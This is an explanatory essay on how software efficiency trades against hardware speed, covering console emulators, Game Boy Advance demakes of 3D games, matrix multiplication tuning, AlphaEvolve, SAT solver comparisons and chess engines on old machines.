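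NESticle came out in April 1997 and became the most popular NES emulator of the decade, though it ran only a handful of games at first. The first 486 processors ran at 25 MHz and later ones at up to 100 MHz. The NES's processor runs at about 1.79 MHz, according to NESdev, so a 25 MHz PC has about 14 cycles for each of the console's. At an average of 3.5 cycles per instruction, the console executes about 510,000 instructions a second, which leaves the PC about 49 cycles to emulate each one. Those cycles also have to cover the picture and sound, which is tight but possible for good assembly code, especially if the emulator skips frames.

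To emulate a Super Nintendo game, the same PC would have only 7 cycles for each cycle of the console's main processor, or about 28 per instruction. It would also have to emulate more complicated graphics and a second processor for the sound. The developers of ZSNES listed a 386, an even older processor, as the minimum needed to start the program, but they recommended a 100 MHz Pentium. They recommended 166 MHz for the display mode with 65,536 colours, which the emulator needed to show transparent effects properly, and 200 MHz for games with the SuperFX chip. A Pentium also does more in each cycle than a 486, so the recommended PC was well over four times as fast as a 25 MHz 486.

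Archaic Ruins reported full speed with sound on the 100 MHz Pentium, but players remember it less favourably. According to Boing Boing's *Legendary emulator ZSNES rewritten from scratch*, ZSNES did not run so well on a Pentium 133, and a user of VOGONS, a forum about old PC software, thinks the sound needs a Pentium MMX, a later model. The 100 MHz figure is therefore probably a best case, with few colours and some skipped frames.

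It also ran some well-known games badly or not at all, such as Star Fox, Pilotwings, Mega Man X2 and Super Mario RPG, which have extra chips in their cartridges. By about 2007 ZSNES handled most such chips, but it needed a 233 MHz Pentium II and its developers recommended 500 MHz. It still failed on games that needed special timing.

### High-level emulation and the Nintendo 64

The Nintendo 64 came out in 1996 with a main processor running at 93.75 MHz, 26 times the Super Nintendo's clock speed. On 28 January 1999, two programmers who called themselves Epsilon and RealityMan released UltraHLE. According to the Emulation General Wiki, it was the first emulator to run the console's games at a playable speed on a typical PC of the time.

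The usual methods could not have achieved this. A Pentium II of early 1999 ran at 450 MHz at most, fewer than five cycles for each cycle of the console's processor. The console's processor could execute close to one instruction per cycle at its best, so an interpreter that used even 20 PC cycles for each instruction would have needed almost 1.9 GHz, and the graphics were even harder to emulate.

Copetti explains that a Nintendo 64 game prepares a display list, a series of graphics commands and their data, and passes it to a processor inside the graphics chip. That processor runs a program of at most 1,000 instructions, called microcode, which works out where each triangle belongs on the screen and how much light falls on it. A separate part of the chip then fills in the pixels.

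A low-level emulator would execute the microcode one instruction at a time. Many of these instructions work on eight numbers at once, and the console processor that runs them operates at 62.5 MHz, so it could do up to 500 million small calculations a second. The fastest Pentium II had only 450 million cycles a second for the entire emulation.

High-level emulation skips the microcode. The emulator reads the display list itself, finds the triangles and their textures, and passes them to the PC's 3D graphics card. The card draws roughly the same picture without following the console's steps. This was practical because Nintendo supplied developers with a small choice of microcode versions, so one replacement could serve many games.

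Developers also wrote most Nintendo 64 games in C and used the same standard Nintendo routines, including a small operating system. When a game called a routine that the emulator recognised, the emulator could run a PC version of it instead.

Super Nintendo games had few standard routines that an emulator could replace. Their programmers changed the graphics chip's settings directly, whenever they chose, and two games could produce similar pictures in quite different ways, so an emulator had to imitate the chip. The extra chips in some cartridges were an exception because each did a fixed set of calculations. ZSNES's version of one of them, the DSP-1, was a small example of high-level emulation.

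The Nintendo 64 needed less computing power to emulate, relative to its speed, than the older Super Nintendo. A rough emulation of the Nintendo 64 also needed less computing power in total than an exact emulation of the Super Nintendo. A high-end PC could emulate Super Mario 64 in 1999, but bsnes, a later emulator built to reproduce the Super Nintendo exactly, needed a Core 2 processor.

UltraHLE gained speed by giving up compatibility. Archaic Ruins' *UltraHLE* (1999) describes it as tailor-made for popular games such as Super Mario 64 and Zelda, and Near counted only two games that worked in the official release. The programmers withdrew it within hours. The Register's *N64 emulator vanishes after lawsuit threat* (1999) reported that Nintendo was considering a lawsuit, though the site that hosted the program blamed its disappearance on the huge demand. Other people then published settings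 files for individual games. According to Archaic Ruins' *Nintendo 64 Emulator Archive*, these raised the number of working games to more than 40, out of a library that eventually reached almost 400.

The program also depended on particular hardware. By default it ran only with a 3dfx Voodoo card, according to Emulator Zone.

A rival emulator, Project UnReality, appeared a year before UltraHLE and tried to reproduce more of the console's inner workings. It reached the title screens of Mortal Kombat Trilogy and Wave Race 64 but was very far from running games at full speed. Its developers stopped work in 1998, so nobody knows how far their approach would have got.

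mGBA's developer describes the general drawbacks of the method. The replacement code does its work all at once, which makes it almost impossible to keep the other chips at the right point in time. The programmer has to study the microcode as well as the hardware, and early versions tend to have many bugs that a low-level emulator would not have. A game with unusual microcode needs new work before it shows anything. For recent consoles, though, the developer considers high-level emulation practically unavoidable.

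### Clock speeds compared

The table divides the PC's clock speed by that of the console's main processor. The higan rows use the Core i7 clock speeds estimated above for full-speed emulation.

| Console | Emulator | Approach | PC clock speed | PC clock ÷ console clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 1.79 MHz | NESticle, 1997 | Rough | 25 MHz (the popular figure) | 14 |
| NES | NES496, 1998 | Rough, written in C++ | 133 MHz | 74 |
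| NES | Nestopia, 2000s | Accurate | 800 MHz | 450 |
| Super Nintendo, 3.58 MHz | ZSNES, late 1990s | Rough | 100 MHz | 28 |
| Super Nintendo | ZSNES, about 2007 | Rough, more complete | 233 MHz | 65 |
| Super Nintendo | higan, Zelda 3 | Cycle-accurate | 2,000 MHz | 560 |
| Super Nintendo | higan, Mega Man X3 | Cycle-accurate, with extra chip | 4,100 MHz | 1,150 |
| Nintendo 64, 93.75 MHz | UltraHLE, 1999 | High-level | 233 to 450 MHz (the Pentium II range) | 2.5 to 5 |

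On the Super Nintendo, the ratio for cycle-accurate emulation was about twenty times that of the first ZSNES. The true difference in compute is larger, because a Core i7 does far more in each cycle than a Pentium. UltraHLE's ratio understates the compute it used, because it leaves out the 3D card, which did most of the drawing.

Every ratio in the table is above 1. Rough emulators needed a PC with a much faster clock than the console's, even after their programmers gave up much of the accuracy and wrote the important routines in assembly. The table shows that exact emulation takes a lot of compute, but it gives no evidence that the consoles were wasteful. Even a rough emulator has to decode the game's instructions in software, which the console does in hardware.

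### Translating the whole game in advance

Programmers can also do the translation before anyone plays the game, which is called static recompilation. A tool turns each instruction in the game's machine code into a line or two of a language such as C. For example, an instruction that adds 8 to a register becomes a line that adds 8 to a variable. An ordinary compiler then turns that code into a program for the PC, and the programmers link it to new code for graphics, sound and the controller.

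A statically recompiled game spends no time on decoding or translation as it runs, and the compiler can take minutes to optimise code that a dynamic recompiler has to translate in a fraction of a frame. But the static recompiler has to distinguish the game's instructions from its pictures and other data, which look alike in the file. It also has to handle jumps whose destination the game calculates as it runs. A dynamic recompiler avoids both difficulties because it translates only the code that the game reaches. Static recompilation also produces a PC version of only one game, so at least part of the work of fitting it to the PC has to be repeated for the next.

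The resulting C code is correct but almost unreadable. Decompilation aims to recover source code that a person can understand and change, with meaningful names and a sensible structure. Hobbyists test their work by compiling the recovered code with the original developers' compiler and comparing the result with the game. If every byte matches, the recovered code is equivalent to the original.

Volunteer teams used to spend years decompiling a single game. By October 2026, hobbyists were doing this work with AI agents, programs in which an AI model writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because software can check each attempt against the original. An agent can rewrite a function, compile it, find which bytes differ and try again without waiting for a person to review it.

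Some of the people who built the field disliked the change. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported that decomp.dev, a hobbyist site for such projects, announced its closure on 15 October and blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work.

AI agents save programmers time in recovering a game's source code. The recovered game does not automatically need less compute than the original, but a programmer who has the source code can replace the game's algorithms and rewrite its slowest routines, which neither an emulator nor a recompiler can do.

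## How can a console game run on a machine slower than the console?

A programmer can make a game run on a machine slower than its original console by rewriting the game for that machine and reducing what it displays. Fans have done this on the Game Boy Advance with two 3D games from 1996, Tomb Raider and Super Mario 64. The handheld's 16.78 MHz processor has half the clock speed of the PlayStation's and less than a fifth of the Nintendo 64's. An emulator could not run these games at full speed on the Game Boy Advance, because even rough emulators need several host cycles for each console cycle, and the handheld has less than one.

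### Tomb Raider

The PlayStation ran Tomb Raider on a 33.9 MHz processor, with a separate chip to fill in the pixels. The Game Boy Advance has no chip that draws triangles, so a 3D game has to calculate its pixels on the main processor.

Timur Gagiev, known as XProger, wrote OpenLara, a free replacement for Tomb Raider's engine. The engine handles movement, physics and drawing, and is separate from the game's levels, pictures and sounds. OpenLara already ran on machines such as the original Xbox and the iPhone, but Gagiev had to rewrite it completely for older processors. Lilly, in *Modder Ports PS1 Classic Tomb Raider To Game Boy Advance Handheld*, quotes Gagiev explaining that the new engine works on chips with no hardware for fractional numbers, or even for dividing whole ones. It draws the picture in software, and Gagiev wrote the matrix calculations, which turn the scene to face the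 camera, in assembly language.

The work took more than a year, and Kotaku reported that Gagiev did not know at the start whether the handheld could run the game. The first public version had Lara's house and two other levels. GameBrew reported that it left out the video sequences. TheGamer reported that it kept the music and sounds and ran at close to 20 frames a second. The port's cartridge contains no extra processors, unlike some Super Nintendo cartridges. Nintendo Life quotes a YouTuber who examined the port and found "nothing but code running on the GBA hardware".

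OpenLara also draws a smaller picture. It uses a display mode of 160 by 128 pixels instead of the handheld screen's full 240 by 160 (Gameblabla, 2022, *OpenLara Port ideas (Part 1)*), which leaves 20,480 pixels to calculate instead of 38,400. The handheld has a full-resolution mode with the same range of colours, but that mode leaves no room in display memory for a second picture, so the player could see each frame while the processor was still drawing it. Another mode has room for two full-size pictures but allows only 256 colours, fewer than the PlayStation's textures use.

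The same engine ran worse on a much faster machine. Gameblabla reports that an early Nintendo 64 version, which drew its graphics in software, ran at 4 to 6 frames a second, although the console's processor has 5.6 times the clock speed of the Game Boy Advance's. The programmer then moved the drawing to the console's graphics chip, which seemed to help greatly. The early version was probably slower than the Game Boy Advance version mostly because it suited its machine less well, though the two may also have drawn pictures of different sizes.

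### Super Mario 64, twice

Joshua Barretto, a software developer, published the first video of Super Mario 64 on the Game Boy Advance in May 2024. According to Heather, he decided against a port because the handheld was "an order of magnitude slower" than the Nintendo 64 and had neither a graphics chip nor hardware for fractional numbers. He wrote a new game from scratch instead. In the first video, a red triangle ran around the castle grounds. Within a few weeks, Mario had a body and most of his moves, and some scenes reached 30 frames a second (Belancic, 2024, *The impossible port*).

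Barretto's *Super Mario 64, GBA Edition* describes the program as a "demake", a remake for weaker hardware, and as a technical demonstration rather than a complete game. The program does not aim to copy the original's mechanics exactly. Its feature list, which may be out of date, still marks the enemies as unfinished. In 2024 Barretto told Belancic that adding them would depend on how much processor time was left.

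Tobias Friedly ported *Super Mario 64* to the Game Boy Advance, starting from source code that hobbyists had recovered by decompiling the original game. As he explains in Time Extension's *I've Spent Too Much Time On This*, the handheld's processor runs at about 16 million cycles a second, so a game that needs 16 million cycles per frame runs at one frame a second. Reaching even that speed took a great deal of work. The port now runs at 5 to 15 frames a second, depending on the level, and he considers it playable, though the picture is still rough. According to Santabarbara, in *The Original Super Mario 64 Is Now Playable On GBA*, the work included removing calculations with fractional numbers and adapting the physics of Mario's movement.

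In June 2026 Friedly also released a version for the Nintendo DS. The DS's main processor runs at 67 MHz, still slower than the Nintendo 64's, but the DS has 3D graphics hardware. The main obstacle was memory. Hackaday's *Nintendo DS Port Of Super Mario 64 Released With Multiplayer Support* (2026) explains that an existing version for the DSi, a later model, loaded the whole game into memory, and the original DS has too little memory for that. Friedly's version reads each piece from storage when the game needs it.

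### Arithmetic with whole numbers

To draw a 3D scene, a game works out where the corners of each triangle are relative to the camera, divides their positions by their distance so that distant objects look smaller, and then fills in the pixels. The Nintendo 64's graphics chip does almost all of this. The Game Boy Advance's main processor does this work as well as the physics, using only whole-number arithmetic.

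A program can imitate fractional arithmetic on such a processor, but each operation takes dozens of instructions. The ports instead use fixed-point numbers, which count in units of a small fraction. Barretto stores Mario's velocity in units of 1/4,096, so the program represents 2.5 as 10,240 and 1.5 as 6,144. Adding two such numbers is ordinary integer addition. To multiply them, the processor calculates 10,240 × 6,144 = 62,914,560 and divides by 4,096 to get 15,360, which represents 3.75. The division is fast because 4,096 is a power of two, so the processor only has to shift the binary digits twelve places.

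Fixed-point numbers are less precise when they are small, and they overflow when they get too large. Mario fell through one floor, and Barretto spent a long time on the problem before finding that a number in one of the checks had overflowed. The original game's models also have tiny cracks between triangles. The Nintendo 64's more precise arithmetic and overlapping triangles hide these cracks, but on the Game Boy Advance the cracks became visible gaps, and Barretto saw no fix except repairing the models by hand.

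Some calculations are still slow in fixed-point arithmetic. *3D Rendering on an Arduboy* (a1k0n, 2017) describes drawing a teapot with 240 faces on a tiny game device with an 8-bit processor. After a1k0n replaced the fractional arithmetic with fixed-point, the program still spent nearly all its time multiplying and dividing 32-bit numbers, and division was especially slow. The Game Boy Advance multiplies quickly but has no division instruction, so Barretto avoided division entirely in the code that stops Mario from walking through walls and floors.

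### Tables and fast memory

A lookup table is a common way to avoid division. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by one third, so a programmer can store 65,536 ÷ 3, or about 21,845, in a table in advance. To divide 100 by 3, the program multiplies 100 by 21,845 and shifts the result sixteen binary places, which gives about 33.3. Programmers also often use tables for the sines and cosines that a 3D game needs whenever something turns.

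Whether a table saves time depends on how long the machine takes to read it. On the Game Boy Advance, reading a 16-bit number takes one cycle from the 32 kilobytes of memory inside the main chip, three from the 256 kilobytes outside it and five from the cartridge (Sanglard 2020, *The polygons of Another World*). The processor has no cache, so a programmer knows these times in advance. The games blog Set Side B reports that Kaze Emanuar, who has spent years modifying Super Mario 64 for the original Nintendo 64, found that reading sines from a table took longer than calculating them, because the table had to come from the console's slow main memory.

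The same differences in memory speed affect how quickly the processor fetches the program's instructions. A normal instruction on the Game Boy Advance is 32 bits long and takes one cycle to fetch from the fast memory and six from the slow memory. The processor can also run more compact 16-bit instructions, which suit the narrow connection to the cartridge. Cyril Cogordan used both in his version of Another World, an adventure game drawn with flat polygons. He left most of the game on the cartridge as 16-bit instructions and put the few routines that fill and copy the picture into fast memory as 32-bit instructions.

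Cogordan's drawing routine also writes two pixels at a time, because the display memory accepts 16 bits per write and each pixel takes 8. He first tried the handheld's hardware for copying blocks of memory, but the processor could do nothing else during each copy, and the sound stuttered. The finished game ran at 12 to 20 frames a second.

Small savings matter because these routines run for every pixel. On a full screen, one extra cycle per pixel takes 38,400 cycles a frame, which at 15 frames a second is 3.4% of the processor's time. Barretto found that adding textures, the pictures that cover surfaces, roughly doubled the running time of his innermost drawing loop. Transparency took a lot of work to add, but in the end it needed only one extra instruction per pixel. He later wrote that he was tuning many loops instruction by instruction, with diminishing returns.

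Barretto gained some of his speed by removing most of the game's memory safety checks. He wrote the game in Rust, a language that normally checks that a program stays inside the memory set aside for each list of data. These checks slow an old processor much more than a modern one. Without them, drawing errors occasionally corrupt the game's colours. Barretto accepted this because little can go wrong on a handheld beyond a damaged save file, but he warns other programmers not to copy the practice.

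Barretto also moved some calculations to the PC on which he builds the game. Before the game runs, a program processes the level's triangles and computes a flat colour for surfaces that do not need a texture. This work takes the same amount of compute on either machine, but the PC does it only once, while the Game Boy Advance would have to do it repeatedly.

### Better code or a smaller task?

The ports also draw fewer pixels than the originals. The table compares the cycles available for each frame with the number of pixels on the screen, assuming that Friedly's port uses the whole screen.

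| Game and machine | Frames a second | Processor cycles per frame | Pixels per frame | Pixels a second | What fills in the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario 64, Nintendo 64 | 30 | 3.1 million | 76,800 | 2.3 million | Graphics chip |
| Friedly's port, slowest levels | 5 | 3.4 million | 38,400 | 192,000 | Main processor |
| Friedly's port, fastest levels | 15 | 1.1 million | 38,400 | 576,000 | Main processor |
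| OpenLara, Game Boy Advance | 20 | 0.84 million | 20,480 | 410,000 | Main processor |

Friedly's port runs on a processor with a clock 5.6 times slower than the Nintendo 64's. At 5 frames a second, the lower frame rate alone makes up for the slower clock, and the port has slightly more processor cycles per frame than the original had. At 15 frames a second, it has about a third as many as the original. It draws between a quarter and a twelfth as many pixels per second as the Nintendo 64.

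Showing less therefore roughly makes up for the slower clock, but not for the missing graphics chip. At 15 frames a second, the Game Boy Advance has 29 cycles for each pixel, and those cycles have to cover the physics, the positions of the triangles and the sound as well as drawing the pixel. An ordinary translation of the code would be far too slow, as Friedly's own progress shows. He cut the cycles per frame from about 16 million to between 1.1 and 3.4 million, a gain of 5 to 15 times on the same machine. Some of that gain may have come from simpler scenes, and neither Time Extension nor Santabarbara gives figures that would separate this from the effect of better code.

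Barretto reduced the work further by building Mario from 134 triangles instead of the original's 764 and by rendering at a lower resolution than the handheld's screen. The fastest scenes reach 30 frames a second, or 560,000 cycles a frame, but they lack the original's full set of characters and objects.

OpenLara is closest to its original in processor cycles per frame. At 30 frames a second, the PlayStation's processor would have had 1.1 million cycles for each frame, and at 20 frames a second the Game Boy Advance's has three quarters as many. But the Game Boy Advance's processor also has to fill in the pixels itself, which leaves 41 cycles for each one. It manages this partly by drawing a small picture.

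These ports are evidence that a 16.78 MHz processor can run recognisable versions of both games. They set an upper bound on the compute needed for that task, which is looser than the one the consoles performed. Nobody has made a Game Boy Advance produce the Nintendo 64's picture at the Nintendo 64's frame rate, and the figures above give no reason to expect it.

### The same game on the original console

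Emanuar made a game run faster on the same console. Around the fourth level of a game he was building on the Super Mario 64 engine, he noticed a spot that ran at 9 frames a second. He examined the engine, found it "truly, truly terrible" and began to rewrite it. In Software Engineering Daily's *Kaze Emanuar* (2024), he said that the same spot now runs at 60 frames a second. The time per frame fell from 111 milliseconds to 17, a factor of 6.7.

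Much of the gain came from using main memory less. The Nintendo 64's processor and graphics chip share one main memory, a design Copetti attributes to manufacturing costs. When the processor reads from that memory, the graphics chip may have to wait. This is why Emanuar found that speeding up processor code unrelated to drawing often sped up the drawing too. He arranged code and data so that a whole task, such as producing the sound, fit in the processor's cache and rarely needed main memory.

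Programmers often unroll a loop, writing out its contents several times so that the processor spends less time counting and jumping back to the start, but the longer code takes up more memory. Hackaday's *Optimized Super Mario 64 Offers Exciting Possibilities* (2022) explains that Emanuar told the compiler to produce smaller code, with no unrolling, because fetching the longer code took more time than unrolling saved. According to Set Side B's *Mario 64's Optimization Paradox*, he considers memory access, not the number of triangles, to be the console's real limit.

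Speeding up one part of a game shortens the time for a whole frame by a smaller proportion. eXputer's *Modder Spends Weeks To Fix Entire Super Mario 64 Source Code* lists gains of 24% for sound and 70 to 90% for rendering, but the time for a complete frame fell by only 22.5%. That version also ran with the console's memory expansion fitted, so the hardware differed slightly from what Nintendo had designed the game for.

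Other gains came from skipping work whose results never reach the screen. Newer code for the graphics chip can skip parts of a model that lie entirely within an area the programmer has marked on the screen, for instance because something else will cover it. 80 Level's *Occlusion Culling System For Optimized Rendering On Nintendo 64* reports a gain of 10 to 20% in some places.

The factor of 6.7 is an extreme case from one slow spot in a fan-made level, and the levels Nintendo shipped mostly ran acceptably. Still, Emanuar's better code improved both speed and graphics. Tom's Hardware's *The N64 is still being pushed past its limits, 28 years later* (2024) reports that the engine runs at 45 to 60 frames a second on real hardware, with more detailed graphics than the original game.

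Nintendo's programmers had reasons to stop optimizing earlier than Emanuar did. Super Mario 64 was a launch title, so they were working to a deadline on new hardware with much poorer tools. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Why Super Mario 64 Wastes So Much Memory* (2025) objected that it is easy to feel superior after other people have spent decades taking the hardware apart. Emanuar also had the decompiled source code, which let him work in C instead of changing machine instructions one at a time. With it, he added a two-player split-screen mode in a week while still learning C.

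### The same answer on the same server

People can dispute whether two versions of a game do the same work, but there is almost nothing to dispute with the matrix multiplication that Chen demonstrated, because every version must produce the same grid of numbers apart from tiny rounding differences. The 2020 article by Leiserson and colleagues reports the same experiment. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, moving the program from Python to C made it 47 times faster, and all the steps together made it 62,806 times faster.

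The MIT course uses a separate set of measurements, which Chen presented. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) lists every step, and each running time is the fastest of five runs.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over the previous version | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
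| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Grids split to fit the caches | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses instructions for several numbers at once | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Programmer chooses those instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |
| Intel's MKL, a ready-made library | 0.41 | 0.95 | 51,497 |

Changing the language gave a factor of 18. The remaining factor of about 2,900 came from changes that a programmer could make only after replacing Python's slow loops. Another factor of 18, included in the 2,900, came from using previously idle cores, which shortens the running time but does not reduce the arithmetic.

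Programmers who need to multiply large matrices, even in Python, normally call a library such as MKL, which gives them almost the whole gain in the table with one call. The blog post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a similar test on smaller, 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. A library call from Python took about 40 milliseconds, while simple Python loops took over two minutes, more than 3,000 times as long. The experiment measures how much slower naive code can be, but people seldom run code that naive for this task.

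Tuned code is also specific to a machine. Schardl ran the version that splits the grids on a newer server with 48 cores and a peak rate 5.5 times as high. The time fell only from 1.30 seconds to 1.09, so the program was using less than 3% of the new machine's peak rate. Letting the compiler use the new processor's widest instructions cut the time to 0.82 seconds. Rewriting the core of the calculation by hand cut it to 0.052 seconds, and the program then ran at 58% of the peak rate.

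The hand-written version reads and writes memory less often. For example, if the program has to produce 16 entries of the answer, each the sum of 16 products, and can handle four numbers at once, the compiler's version takes 208 reads and writes, because it fetches the running totals from memory, adds to them and writes them back at each of the 16 steps. The hand-written version calculates a different group of 16 entries, a square block, and keeps all its totals in registers until they are complete, so it takes 88. It also goes through the grids in an order that makes better use of the caches.

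Schardl then tried another arrangement that needed half as many reads and slightly fewer instructions. It took 0.063 seconds, longer than before, so choosing by operation count would have meant choosing the slower program. The new arrangement relied on rearranging numbers within registers, and only one unit in each core of that processor could do this, so the instructions queued up.

### Code tuned by AI

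AI systems now do some of this tuning. Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs. Language models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The AI agents that decompile games work in a similar way.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks resembled the matrix experiment. Training Google's Gemini models involves multiplying very large matrices, which the program has to split into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them than the one Google's experts had designed. This made the multiplication kernel, a small routine that runs over and over, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which would mean the kernel took up about 5% of that time.

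AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a routine for the main calculation in most language models, by up to 32.5%. FlashAttention was already designed to limit data transfer between a chip and its memory, but AlphaEvolve rewrote its low-level instructions, which engineers usually leave to the compiler. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

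These gains are tiny next to 53,292, mainly because the starting points differ so much. Google's engineers had strong reasons to tune code that runs on thousands of expensive chips, where even a 1% gain is worthwhile, so AlphaEvolve had little inefficiency left to remove.

### Why so much software stays slow

In May 2025 the programmer John Carmack, who wrote the engines of Doom and Quake, argued that "more of the world than many might imagine could run on outdated hardware" if optimisation were truly a priority, as quoted by TechSpot. He was answering the security researcher LaurieWired, who had asked what would happen if factories could never make another new chip design. Carmack expected scarce compute to become expensive enough to make companies switch from products built out of many small interpreted programs that exchange messages to single programs in fast compiled code.

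The matrix experiment supports part of this, since it shows that a program that spends its time in interpreted loops can become tens of times faster by moving to a compiled language. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary business program, which may spend much of its time waiting for a disk or a network. Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains from software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

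The main reply to Carmack is that programmers' time has been scarcer than compute. Leiserson makes this point in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *If transistors can't get smaller, then coders have to get smarter* (2020), explaining that for decades programmers could focus on making code easier to write because the next generation of chips would make up for its slowness. Programmers also give up speed for other properties. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), Leiserson lists reliability, clarity and ease of maintenance among the properties that matter more than performance, and compares performance to a currency that programmers spend to get them.

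Suppose a server costs $3 an hour and a programmer costs $100 an hour. The six-hour Python run then costs about $18. A week spent tuning the program costs $4,000 and pays for itself after about 230 runs. Tuning therefore makes sense for a company that needs the answer every minute, but not for someone who needs it once.

The fans who ported these games worked for pleasure and could spend a year on a few levels, but a commercial studio has to weigh the cost of that work. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article described the choice as paying 20 engineers for a year to fit a game onto old hardware, or releasing new hardware and finishing the game a year sooner.

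AI agents could shift the balance from buying faster machines toward tuning software by making tuning cheaper, particularly where a computer can check both the result and the running time. People would still have reason to buy faster machines. Carmack acknowledged that innovative new products would become much rarer without very cheap and plentiful compute.

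## Have better algorithms or faster machines contributed more?

Since the 1980s, better software has sped up many kinds of calculation by about as much as faster hardware has, though the balance varies a lot by problem. Researchers can compare the two by running old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one. These tests usually measure better algorithms and better implementations together, because the programs improved in both ways.

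### Old and new programs for logic problems

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. The task is to find values that meet every condition, or to show that none exist. For example, the conditions "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C" are all met when A and C are true and B is false. Three variables have only eight combinations, but 100 variables have about 10^30, so a solver has to rule out most combinations without trying them.

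*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server with a 3 GHz processor against solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The researchers also ran each group of solvers on the other computer. The table gives the number of problems solved.

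| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

The two teams, new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new one, each solved 124 problems, counting a problem as solved if any solver on the team solved it. By the same count, the old solvers on the old computer solved 87, so changing only the software or only the hardware added 37 problems, while changing both added 111. Individual solvers did somewhat better on the team with new software, averaging 94 problems against 80.

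The averages hide large differences between solvers. Twenty years of hardware progress barely helped Grasp, but it let siege solve two and a half times as many problems. MapleSat won the 2019 solver competition, but on the old computer it solved fewer problems than siege did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it for modern machines. Lingeling's results fit this explanation, since its 2013 version solved 87 problems on the old computer and its 2019 version only 70.

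The choice of problems also affects the result. The researchers deliberately chose problems that suited both teams. They rejected one older collection because nearly all of it was trivial for modern solvers, and many recent competition problems because they were too big for the old computer. Every solver ran on a single core, so the comparison leaves out much of the hardware progress since 1999. Counting solved problems also doesn't measure how many times faster either team was.

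The starting date matters too, because the contest began after the biggest change in method. In the early 1990s the main solvers guessed a value for one variable, worked out what followed, and went back when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, so that they do not repeat the mistake. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, took over in the late 1990s, and Grasp already used it.

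To test that change, Fichte and colleagues ran programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special tricks. His program for the older method solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one, so the faster machine did not help it. His program with clause learning solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. However, when a separate program simplified each problem first, the older method solved 45 on the new computer, more than clause learning solved on the old one.

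### Could a 1994 PC have beaten Kasparov?

If new software makes an old computer much more capable, the computer always had that capacity, but nobody knew how to use it. Hardware overhang means that existing machines could do far more than current software makes them do.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke estimated the size of the hardware overhang for chess. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue, which contained 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

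The experiment used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its time. It played thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, with a limit on the number of positions it could examine. hippke then used published benchmarks to work out the processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), needed to examine that many positions in the time allowed.

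In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64%. Stockfish's rating fell from about 3,400 on a modern PC to 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 from 1994 reaches about 70 MIPS, so on this estimate an ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

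But nobody ran Stockfish on a 486 for this test. The experiment gave the program 1 gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine. Old processors also examine fewer positions per instruction. hippke told a reader that a 150 MHz Pentium examines about 20 positions per million instructions and a recent processor about 47. That makes the 486 about half as fast as the estimate assumes, a difference of roughly 18 months of hardware progress. The comparison also assumes that ratings from games between programs are equivalent to Kasparov's rating, which he earned against people.

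Comparisons with Deep Blue make the overhang look larger than other comparisons do. One reader pointed out that, on hippke's graph, Stockfish matched the PC programs of about 2000 with roughly 30 times less compute. Another objected that the result shows an overhang in 1997 but is not evidence of one today, because chess programs may now be close to the best possible. The same reader noted that adding binary numbers never had an overhang, since the first method a sensible person thinks of is nearly optimal. hippke also expected diminishing returns, and guessed that the gain on slow machines would stay below a factor of 1,000.

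In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke put Stockfish 8 at a rating of about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC in 1997. The advantage was smaller for programs that use neural networks, such as Leela Chess Zero, which needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach 3,000 on an old processor.

Running a new program on an old machine tends to understate progress in software, because its programmers designed it for a faster machine. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes two matches. In one, both programs run on the old hardware, and the testers reduce the new program's compute until it only just wins. In the other, both run on new hardware, and the testers increase the old program's compute until it catches up. The old program probably makes poor use of the extra compute, so the second match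 is likely to favour the new software.

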